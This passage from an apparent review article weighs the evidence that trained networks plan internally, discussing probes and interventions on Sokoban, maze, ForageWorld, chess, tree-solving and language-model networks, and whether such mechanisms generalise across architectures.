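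The choice of concept mattered less in Sokoban. Reversing the labels, so that they recorded how the agent leaves a square or how a box arrives on one, lowered the scores only slightly or moderately. This makes it less likely that the finding depends on a lucky choice of concept.

A failed probe does not show that an agent has no plan, as the Sokoban agent illustrates. Bush and colleagues tested whether it stores a timed list of its next ten actions, using probes that read a whole layer. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as their one-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The researchers concluded that the agent doesn't plan with such a list.

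Testing only for a timed list might have revealed no plan in a network that has one. The agent's map of arrows contains several paths but doesn't show which one the agent will follow first, so a linear probe can't easily turn it into a timed list. Similarly, the failure of the original concept in Mini PacMan is evidence against only one of many ways to represent a plan.

### Mazes and goals

Researchers have also studied agents that have to find objects in mazes. Their work shows how a network can represent a goal, which is only one part of a plan.

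*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studies an agent trained on Maze, one of the Procgen games, which generate new levels automatically. The agent looks for a piece of cheese. The paper identifies "cheese channels" in the agent's network and shows that disabling them can change where the agent goes.

Other researchers later studied Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent needs up to three keys to reach a gem. It must always collect them in the order blue, green, red. The researchers trained a small convolutional network and found no separate channels for the different keys. The same channels responded to all the objects, and their activation strength varied with the object the agent was pursuing.

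One test of this used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without intervention, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 instead made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate the maze in both cases, so the interventions affected its destination more than its ability to get there.

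In the maze network, strongly negative activations also marked regions the agent still had to visit. Setting these activations to zero in three arms of the maze sent the agent to the fourth arm every time. In the Sokoban DRC, negative activations do almost the opposite, because they erase paths that run into obstacles. An interpretation of negative activations in one network therefore does not carry over to the other.

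The interventions show that the network's activations control which object the agent pursues. However, the researchers' probes decoded only the current target, with up to 99.3% accuracy, and the direction to move in, with up to 67.3% accuracy. Neither is a prediction of a later move. The agent might plan a whole route to its goal, or it might choose a direction at each junction from the shape of the maze, and its network would need to represent the goal in either case.

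An experimenter could separate the two by offering two routes to the same object and editing something halfway along the preferred one. An agent that plans should then take the other route from the start. The Heist experiments changed the destination instead. Most of their results also come from a single saved version of one network, and some of the edits pushed activations far outside their normal range. The researchers consider replication in other environments and architectures the most critical next step.

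### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, an environment designed to resemble the way animals look for food. Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96 by 96 squares, but the agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares, about 1% of the total. It has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. Cows appear in patches that run low as the agent eats them, so it has to leave and come back later. At each step it earns 0.5 points if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below.

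The main agent has a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its memory is a list of 512 numbers with no spatial layout, so the network has no position for each square of the arena. The agent was trained for 3 billion steps and was compared with several variants, including one with no memory, others with smaller memories, and one that had 90% of its weights removed during training. The agent also had an auxiliary task that strongly affected the results, which was to output its current position relative to its starting point. This task doesn't make the agent model-based, because the agent doesn't have to predict what any action would lead to.

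At first the trained agents explored in widening loops around their starting point. Later they mostly walked directly between food patches they had already found. Agents without memory often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Simmons-Edler and colleagues then analysed 7,978 choices of which patch to revisit, made by five agents, using a statistical model that predicts each choice from the agent's history with the patch. The largest effects by far were that agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. Agents also tended to avoid patches where they had met predators, but this effect was much smaller.

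These results are good evidence of memory but weaker evidence of planning, since an agent could score each remembered patch and head for the highest-scoring one without considering what would happen on the way. The preference for recent patches may also partly be a preference for close ones, because an agent is usually still near the patch it has just left, and the statistical model does not include distance.

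The main evidence for planning comes from linear decoders trained to predict, from the GRU's memory at one moment, where the agent had been or would be some number of steps away. The decoders beat chance for up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. For a given agent, the same decoder worked in many arenas, so it had not just learned the layout of one.

This shows that the memory contains information about the agent's future position, but much of that information could come from its current position. The agent starts in the middle of the arena and often returns there. When the agent is far to the east, a decoder can do well by predicting that it will soon be less far east, using only its current position and how agents usually move, without any information about a plan.

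A short calculation shows how much this might help. Let *x* be the agent's distance east of its starting point, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Let ρ be the correlation between *x* now and *x* some number of steps later. The mean squared errors of two simple predictions are:

- The agent will be where it is now: 2σ²(1 − ρ)
- The agent will be at ρ·*x*, a little closer to the middle: σ²(1 − ρ²)

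The squared error of the second prediction is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of the first. If ρ is 0.5, the squared error is 25% lower, or about 13% lower after taking the square root. Simmons-Edler and colleagues based their chance level on the agent's average displacement. If that chance level is close to the error of the first prediction, a decoder could beat chance without reading any plan. The same calculation works backwards in time, which would explain why the decoders reached as far into the past as into the future.

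This explanation alone doesn't account for one of their results. The decoders for past and future positions relied on increasingly different units in the network as the distance in time grew, so the memory must contain something that distinguishes the agent's past positions from its future ones. It could be a plan, but it could also be the agent's direction of travel or the location of the patch it is heading for. As in Heist, the agent could represent its destination without representing a route to it.

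The auxiliary task creates a bigger problem for the planning interpretation. When the researchers trained agents without it, the decoders predicted past and future positions no better than chance. These agents did worse in the largest arenas but moved in much the same way, so the behaviour that looked like planning does not depend on the information that the decoders read. The agents may have stored a plan in a form that a linear decoder can't read, or they may not have needed one. Reward alone produced the map of pushes in the Sokoban DRC, but it did not produce readable future positions in these agents.

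None of this evidence is causal in the way the Sokoban interventions are. Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the memory, the auxiliary task or the ability to hurt predators, then trained new agents. This shows which components agents need in order to learn the task well. But they report no edits to the decoded future position in a trained network, so they have not shown that it guides the agent.

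In a post about the same work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) nevertheless call the decoding results "a strong indicator of planning". They write that the agent plans its visits to patches up to hundreds of steps ahead, although the decoders reached only 50 to 100 steps. They also say the approach transfers readily to other recurrent architectures, but the GRU is the only recurrent unit in their 2025 preprint, which describes adding other architectures as difficult.

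Elsewhere in the post, the same researchers acknowledge that an agent walking towards food might be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment using memory, or following a simple rule. The same caution applies to their decoding results, because the agent's future positions would be fairly predictable in all three cases. ForageWorld gives good evidence that a model-free agent can explore and remember in a large, partly hidden world, but it adds little to the evidence for decision-time planning.

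### Breakout and continuous control

Bush and colleagues believe their method could work for any model-free agent in any environment, and they sketch how they would apply it to Breakout. In this Atari game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They would first probe for the bricks the agent plans to remove with the next ten hits, then check whether the decoded bricks gradually form a hole from the bottom of the wall to the top. Finally, they would edit the activations to make the agent drill through a different part of the wall.

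The third step would be essential because the ball's path after it leaves the paddle determines which brick it will hit next, so a network that only tracks the ball could predict that brick. An agent that always returns the ball in the same way might also drill a hole in a predictable place out of habit. Ten hits, like the 16 steps in Mini PacMan, might be longer or shorter than the agent's real horizon.

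Bush and colleagues also state two assumptions behind the method. One is that the network represents information about a place at a matching position in its activations. They think this may hold for convolutional networks that play Atari games but is unlikely to hold for the fully connected networks commonly used to control simulated robots. If it doesn't hold, a probe would have to read the whole layer.

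The one-square probes in Sokoban were convincing partly because they were so small. A probe that reads a whole layer takes more computing time and may do some of the prediction itself. Interventions are also less precise without a spatial layout. In the DRC, an experimenter can add an arrow at one square and leave the rest of the board alone, but without that layout each edit changes activations that may serve many purposes.

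The other assumption is that the network represents concepts linearly, so that a linear probe can read them. If it doesn't, Bush and colleagues suggest using non-linear probes. These are even more capable of computing the answer themselves. They also don't provide a single vector for each concept that an experimenter could add to the activations. The experimenter would have to search for a change that alters the probe's output, and that change might not affect anything the network uses.

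Planning is also harder to detect in continuous control, where an agent applies forces to a simulated body, because there are no squares to label and momentum makes the near future predictable. The position of a swinging pole half a second from now depends largely on its present angle and speed. A probe that predicts this position may be decoding only the angle and speed, not a plan.

Even agents with a built-in model can do well at such tasks without predicting accurately. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined three systems that learn to predict their own future internal states. They gave each system the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, and had it predict its later internal states step by step. They compared these predictions with the internal states the system computed from the real observations, with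 100% meaning perfect agreement.

One of their tasks was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright. In one test, two of the systems, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, received a single image and the true velocities. TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned from the full physical state, but its predictions 30 steps ahead, well under a second later, scored only 5%. LeWM's predictions scored 94.4%, but it earned a reward of only 195. TD-MPC2 learns from reward, and the researchers suggest that its policy and value networks may make up for a poor model. LeWM chooses actions with a separate planner that relies on the model, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

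They also showed that probes can miss this kind of failure. They gave a planner the true physical state and the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. Probes could still read the state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell as the predictions got worse. Being able to read the present state from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network predicts the future well.

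These results show that a high reward in continuous control is weak evidence of accurate prediction, even in a system built to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them as counterexamples from three simple tasks, not a claim about all such systems. They tested the predictions on random movements, and the models might be more accurate in the situations a trained agent usually encounters. The systems are also model-based, so the results don't show whether model-free agents plan.

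## Networks trained by other methods

The clearest evidence of look-ahead outside Sokoban comes from networks that are not model-free agents. Researchers often cite it alongside the Sokoban findings. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, for example, list chess, Sokoban and an artificial search task together as cases in which a network learned an algorithm. But these networks received very different information during training:

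| Network | What it received in training | Where that came from |
|---|---|---|
| DRC in Sokoban | a reward after each action | the game |
| Leela in chess | a target probability for each move | a tree search |
| Maze solvers | a picture of the correct path | the solved maze |
| Tree solver | the correct path, node by node | the solved tree |
| Language models | the next word of a text | mostly human writers |

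The DRC had to learn from rewards which moves were good. The other networks were trained on answers that a search procedure, a solver or a person had worked out. If these networks look ahead, that shows that a trained network can learn to do so, but not that it would learn to from reward alone.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like MuZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network without the search. The policy network picks a move after a single pass through its layers, and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

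The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. In every layer, it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a square at that square's position, as with the DRC. Attention heads move information between these lists. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that determines how much one square receives from the other.

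Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version of it failed. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

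They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the real position and on an altered one, for example with a piece added or removed. Then they reran it on the real position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this made the correct move much less likely, the decision depended on something stored at that square. They chose alterations that strongly affected this network's move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the test would pick up more than simple pattern recognition.

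They measured the effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched every other square except the first move's destination and the altered square. Patching even the most influential of these squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

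One attention head seems to carry this information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. To block this path, the researchers set a single weight in that head to zero. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, although the network computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position.

Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as a "rook head" for rook moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network works out what the piece would do once it arrived.

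A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Patching a square that matters later changes the move the network makes now, which is the kind of evidence that many of the Sokoban interventions lack. But this result comes only from puzzles that the network solves, and many of these involve sacrifices. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, so they found evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

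### Why Leela's training matters

Leela's training games come from self-play with tree search. If N(a) is the number of times that the search visits move a, the target for the policy network is

π(a) = N(a) / Σ N(b)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. Training adjusts the network's probabilities p(a) to minimise −Σ π(a) ln p(a), which is lowest when p equals π.

If the search spends 600 of 800 visits on a knight sacrifice, the network learns to give that move a probability of 75%, even when the move looks like a blunder until two moves later. The search has already examined those later moves, so the 75% target reflects the results. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches run with an earlier model.

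The DRC never receives a conclusion like this, so the chess result can't show that reward alone produces look-ahead.

However, the target contains only proportions for the first move, not the lines that the search explored. Leela's network had to learn its own way of predicting the search's result, and nobody designed an attention head to connect future squares to present ones. The chess result therefore shows that look-ahead can develop inside a network with more than 80 times as many parameters as the DRC, in a game with an opponent.

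### Longer lines and overridden solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network on longer puzzles. Probes could predict the destination of the seventh move better than chance, though not well. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most kinds of five-move puzzle.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines by where they lead, and it is the best evidence that Leela's network does more than follow a single line.

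The network's methods seem to depend on the position, though. The head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and it matters more when checkmate is near. A different head matters more in longer lines without checkmate. In the DRC, by contrast, the same kernels extend paths everywhere on the board. Cruz also found no significant direct effect from patching the destinations of the opponent's moves, although probes could partly decode them. A chess search has to consider the opponent's replies, so the evidence for search is incomplete. Cruz concludes that the results can't settle whether the network truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

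Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They applied the network's final policy head to each layer's activations to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

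Most of these puzzles (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong here. When they changed the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

This supports their explanation, but the change does more than let through solutions the network has already found. In a general set of puzzles, the changed network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change may simply make the network play more aggressively, which helps in solving puzzles.

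The training target does not explain these failures, because Leela's self-play search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average when the researchers ran it on the puzzles. The network had learned some look-ahead from search but had not learned to follow it reliably. In other agents, too, a future move may not determine what the agent does, even if a probe can read that move and it influences the decision.

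In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4. They broke its computation into features, which are patterns of activation that mostly stand for one thing each, such as a pawn or a threat of checkmate. For each of the network's two preferred moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced it. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of all the distinct features on them. They conclude that the network reasons about different moves in parallel.

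That is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. Leela's network computes each move's score from the activations at its starting square and destination, so different moves should depend on different features even without look-ahead. In the researchers' main example, the network had a checkmate in one move but gave it a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Removing another white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability to 91.7%. A search that looked one move ahead would not have this problem. Lin and colleagues do report an example in which their method reproduces the earlier look-ahead finding, so that finding is probably not limited to one Leela network.

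### Solvers trained on correct answers

Researchers have also studied small networks trained on puzzles with known solutions. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested two such networks in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Other researchers had trained the networks on 50,000 mazes. Each network takes a picture of a maze and returns a picture of the path through it. Like the DRC, they apply the same layers repeatedly, and they can run for longer on harder mazes.

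All the training mazes were 9 by 9 squares, including walls. One of the networks, DT-Net, solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 when it ran for 3,000 rounds. The other, PI-Net, did nearly as well on the smaller mazes but worse on those above 59 by 59.

DT-Net's results on larger mazes suggested that it had learned a general method, but its accuracy fell when the mazes changed in other ways. In training, the starting square was always a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed other starting squares, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Accuracy also fell quickly when they added loops, and running DT-Net for more than 30 rounds did not help on mazes with loops.

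The failures suggested that DT-Net had learned dead-end filling, a simple algorithm that blocks off every dead end, then the new dead ends this creates, until only the path from start to finish remains. If the maze has a loop, the algorithm can leave the whole loop in its answer. DT-Net gave the same answer as dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes, including many where that answer was wrong. The match isn't perfect, however, because DT-Net doesn't work from every starting square, as dead-end filling does.

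This result is a reason to be cautious about behavioural evidence of planning. DT-Net handles new layouts and performs better with more computation, which are two of the three signs of planning that Guez and colleagues proposed. But dead-end filling does not involve proposing a route and predicting where it leads. It resembles how the DRC prunes blocked paths, but not how the DRC constructs paths.

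The training data also affected what the networks learned. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on mazes that included loops, overall accuracy improved, but the networks did worse on larger mazes and no longer seemed to follow an identifiable algorithm. A DRC trained on different Sokoban levels might also learn a different method.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, explained a path-finding network in much more detail. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 randomly generated trees, each with 16 nodes and at most two branches per node. The network receives the root, a goal and a shuffled list of the tree's connections, and must write out the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

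The network chooses the first step by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the root is node 1, the goal is node 9, and the path between them is 1, 4, 7, 9. The first layer stores each connection in one place and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. The second layer finds the connection that leads to 9 and retrieves 7. The third finds the connection that leads to 7 and retrieves 4. Since 4 is directly below the root, the network writes 4. With six layers, it can climb at most five steps this way.

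The researchers checked this account by swapping activations between trees. If the account is right, the attention head in the fourth layer should produce the same output for any two trees with the same node three steps above the goal. They replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that matched in this way. The network kept close to 100% of its performance when the goal was up to five steps away. For more distant goals, the network also works backwards from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. If that fails, it uses a rule of thumb that checks whether the nodes below the current one are dead ends.

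This account is at least as well tested as the one for the DRC, and it shows that a transformer can learn to work backwards from a goal internally. But each node in a tree has only one node above it, so the network never has to choose between routes when working backwards. It was also trained on the complete correct path. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) mathematically analyses what one-layer transformers can learn through gradient descent on a similar task. These transformers write out their intermediate steps, so they have less need to look ahead internally.

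### Planned words in language models

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it would be a kind of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

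Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the language model began the second line of a rhyming poem. Changing such features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. These results contradicted Anthropic's earlier guess that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) bases its definition of planning on this result, which Ameisen had also worked on. The definition requires both forward planning, in which a model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word, and backward planning, in which the same representation also causes it to write suitable words beforehand. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas" and later write it, but this isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

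Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model needs to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. When the researchers removed the features for the planned word, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied these features by five where a model had failed, "an" became more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", so the models seem to use the planned word mainly to override their usual choice.

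The "accountant" features might directly raise the probability of "an". To check, the researchers changed the planning features while keeping all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it probably passes through intermediate features that prepare the article "an".

The Qwen-3 models planned less in rhyming couplets. The largest produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme led into that rhyme no better than the original words did. The researchers found forward planning here but little backward planning.

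They describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. A model may plan in one task but not in another, without a single mechanism for both. In the successful cases, features for a planned word activate other features that prepare the words before it. Since all the models are from the Qwen-3 family, this pattern could reflect how that family was built and trained.

Studies of other model families have mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but in activation patching only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. *What's the plan?* reports that steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, can change the rhyme in many models. Both results could be right, because a model may respond to an added vector even if it makes little use of similar information when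 writing normally.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning after pretraining it on text. The finished model can act and collect rewards, as a model-free agent does, but any planning in it could come from pretraining. Such planning would therefore be weak evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

Human text contains the results of planning. Poets often choose a rhyme before they finish the line, so a network that predicts their words can benefit from anticipating the rhyme. If researchers find a planning circuit in a model after reinforcement learning, the circuit may have existed before that training began. Reinforcement learning might then have strengthened the circuit, taught the model to use it more often, or left it unchanged.

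Comparing a pretrained model before and after reinforcement learning would show what the rewards added, but not what they would produce in a network that starts from random weights, as the DRC did. A pretrained model already has useful concepts, and its first attempts at a task may be good enough to earn rewards that a randomly initialized network would almost never get.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why reinforcement learning might encourage planning. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next word from the correct earlier words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still makes its next prediction from the correct "an", so the mistake does not carry over. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from its own "a". Choosing an article that fits the upcoming noun therefore helps it more than in pretraining.

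This is a hypothesis, and their experiments did not compare the two kinds of training. If it is right, the limited planning in Qwen-3 is weak evidence against planning in model-free agents, which always face the consequences of their earlier moves.

### Which results bear on a shared mechanism

The strongest evidence here that trained networks can look ahead comes from Leela's network, which does so in a hard game, and the tree solver, whose method researchers have traced and tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku and some Qwen-3 models also prepare for later words, though the Qwen-3 models usually do so only a short distance ahead. None of these networks is a model-free agent, so none of the results directly supports even the existence claim.

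Only the tree solver has been explained in enough detail to compare with the DRC. Both networks work backwards from a goal one step at a time and build pieces of a path in parallel, but the DRC also extends paths forwards from the boxes. The DRC reuses the same kernels at every tick, whereas the tree solver retrieves each step from a list and uses a different layer each time. The DRC also suppresses competing routes, which the tree solver doesn't encounter on the way up the tree.

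Information also travels from later moves to earlier ones in Leela's network, but researchers have identified only some of the attention heads involved and don't know how the network chooses a sequence of moves. Working backwards is useful in many problems with a clear goal, so the networks that do it may not use the same algorithm. Researchers can still look for this specific pattern in other model-free agents.

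## Reasons to expect the same mechanism elsewhere, and reasons not to

Researchers can reverse-engineer only a few model-free agents, so claiming that many agents plan as the Sokoban DRC does requires an argument for why other networks would learn the same mechanism. The usual argument is that similar tasks force networks to learn similar solutions. Some evidence supports this, but networks have also learned the same task in different ways, and parts of the Sokoban mechanism probably come more from the DRC's convolutions than from Sokoban.

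### Three levels of sameness

Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. They use the same algorithm if they also take the same steps and produce the same kinds of intermediate results. They have the same implementation if, in addition, matching channels and weights carry out those steps.

Suppose two people add 47 and 38. One works on paper, adding the units, carrying, and then adding the tens. The other adds 40 to 47 and takes away 2. They compute the same function with different algorithms. Someone who adds and carries on an abacus uses the first person's algorithm but implements it differently.

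Two networks share a mechanism if they use the same algorithm. Computing similar functions is not enough, but their implementations don't have to match. Even the five DRC(3,3) networks from different seeds differ slightly in implementation, since they contain different numbers of path channels.

Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how detailed the description is. Many networks could fit "build a route from both ends and drop it if it is blocked", but far fewer fit "extend a route by one square per convolution and erase it with negative values". A claim that networks share an algorithm is therefore not very informative without a list of the steps that have to match.

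### Universality in small networks

The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested this on a family of mathematical tasks. In the main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

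Their account of how the network does this uses matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix M(a) to each rearrangement a so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two rearrangements. The network looks up M(a) and M(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c this score:

score(c) = tr( M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹ )

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace, so c gets the highest score.

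The main network used two of the several suitable families of matrices. The scores predicted from these two families explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only this predicted part of the output, the network's error on new examples (its test loss) fell by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise.

The researchers then trained networks with other architectures, other groups of operations and other seeds. The networks consistently learned the matrix algorithm, but they varied in which families they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them, even between seeds. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. It is evidence against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every network. They conclude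 that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others behave.

If weak universality held for Sokoban, other networks would also extend and prune paths, but with their own arrangements of channels. The extra DRC seeds fit this description. However, networks are unusually likely to converge on the same method in the mathematical tasks, because each input has exactly one right answer and the structure of the problem leaves few compact ways to find it. A Sokoban level usually has many solutions, and the DRC solves nearly all unfiltered levels even though it chooses arbitrarily between some routes. Sokoban therefore constrains the network's method less.

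One could also argue the opposite, that solutions to Sokoban might be more alike because it is much harder than combining rearrangements. A small network can solve an easy task with wasteful methods such as memorising the answers, but only a few methods may fit when the task is hard. Neither argument is strong enough to replace a comparison of actual networks.

We also can't tell from universality alone whether networks plan, because it would hold equally if all the networks of some class solved a task by reflex.

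### The clock and the pizza

A small change to a network can change its algorithm even when the task stays the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, but the networks were trained on the equivalent of a 59-hour clock.

Earlier researchers had found that a small transformer solves this task with an algorithm now called the Clock algorithm. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For example, to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, add 300° and 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

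Zhong and colleagues found another method, which they call the Pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the point halfway between the two being added. For 10 and 3, this point lies at 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair with the same answer has its midpoint on the same line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

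For a circle with angular step *w*, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, so the two methods usually agree. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, so researchers can use the network's output to tell the two algorithms apart.

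The two networks differed mainly in their attention. One was a standard one-layer transformer, which learned the Clock algorithm. Its attention can multiply its inputs, as that algorithm requires. The other network, whose attention was constant and could only combine the numbers in fixed proportions, learned the Pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of the attention and the width of the network, they found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others learned more complex methods.

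The five DRC(3,3) networks with weight-level evidence all share one architecture, so their agreement can't show what algorithm a network with a different architecture would learn. If the learned algorithm also changes sharply with architecture in Sokoban networks, even a moderate change in the number of channels or the kind of layer might produce a different one.

Their results also show that an incorrect account of a network can seem correct. When they examined one circle at a time in the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the network's output, and the Pizza formula explained about 99%. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have taken 75% as rough confirmation. The averaged extension kernels in the other DRC seeds could mislead in a similar way, because two somewhat different algorithms could have similar averages.

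### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Even for a single network, more than one explanation may fit the evidence. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) is about whether the explanations in this field are identifiable.

The problem is clearest for a standard called causal abstraction. To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers link each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. In the DRC, a variable might be the direction in which a box will leave a certain square. Researchers change the variable in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network. If the outputs keep matching, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

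Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this standard becomes empty if the links can be arbitrarily complicated, because any network can then be matched to any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable. As an extreme example, suppose that a network's activations are different for every Sokoban board. A powerful enough link could work out the board from the activations, run A* search on it, and report the result as a variable in the network, even though the link did the search.

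Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear links. That works if networks store information linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a closer match.

The evidence from the Sokoban DRC holds up fairly well against this objection, because its links are small and linear. A network without a spatial layout would probably need more complicated links. So the less a network resembles the DRC, the harder it is to show that the two share an algorithm, even if they do.

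Successful predictions can narrow the choice between explanations. For example, an explanation that only redescribed the DRC's activations would probably not have suggested weight steering. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that an account of the weights applies to all inputs, while an explanation based only on effects measured in particular examples may not hold for others.

### What a capable agent must know

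Another argument for convergence is based on what an agent can do, regardless of how it learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model is an approximation of the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

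Their theorem covers agents that receive a goal as part of their input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal has to be at least 1 − δ times the chance of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, it is then possible to calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

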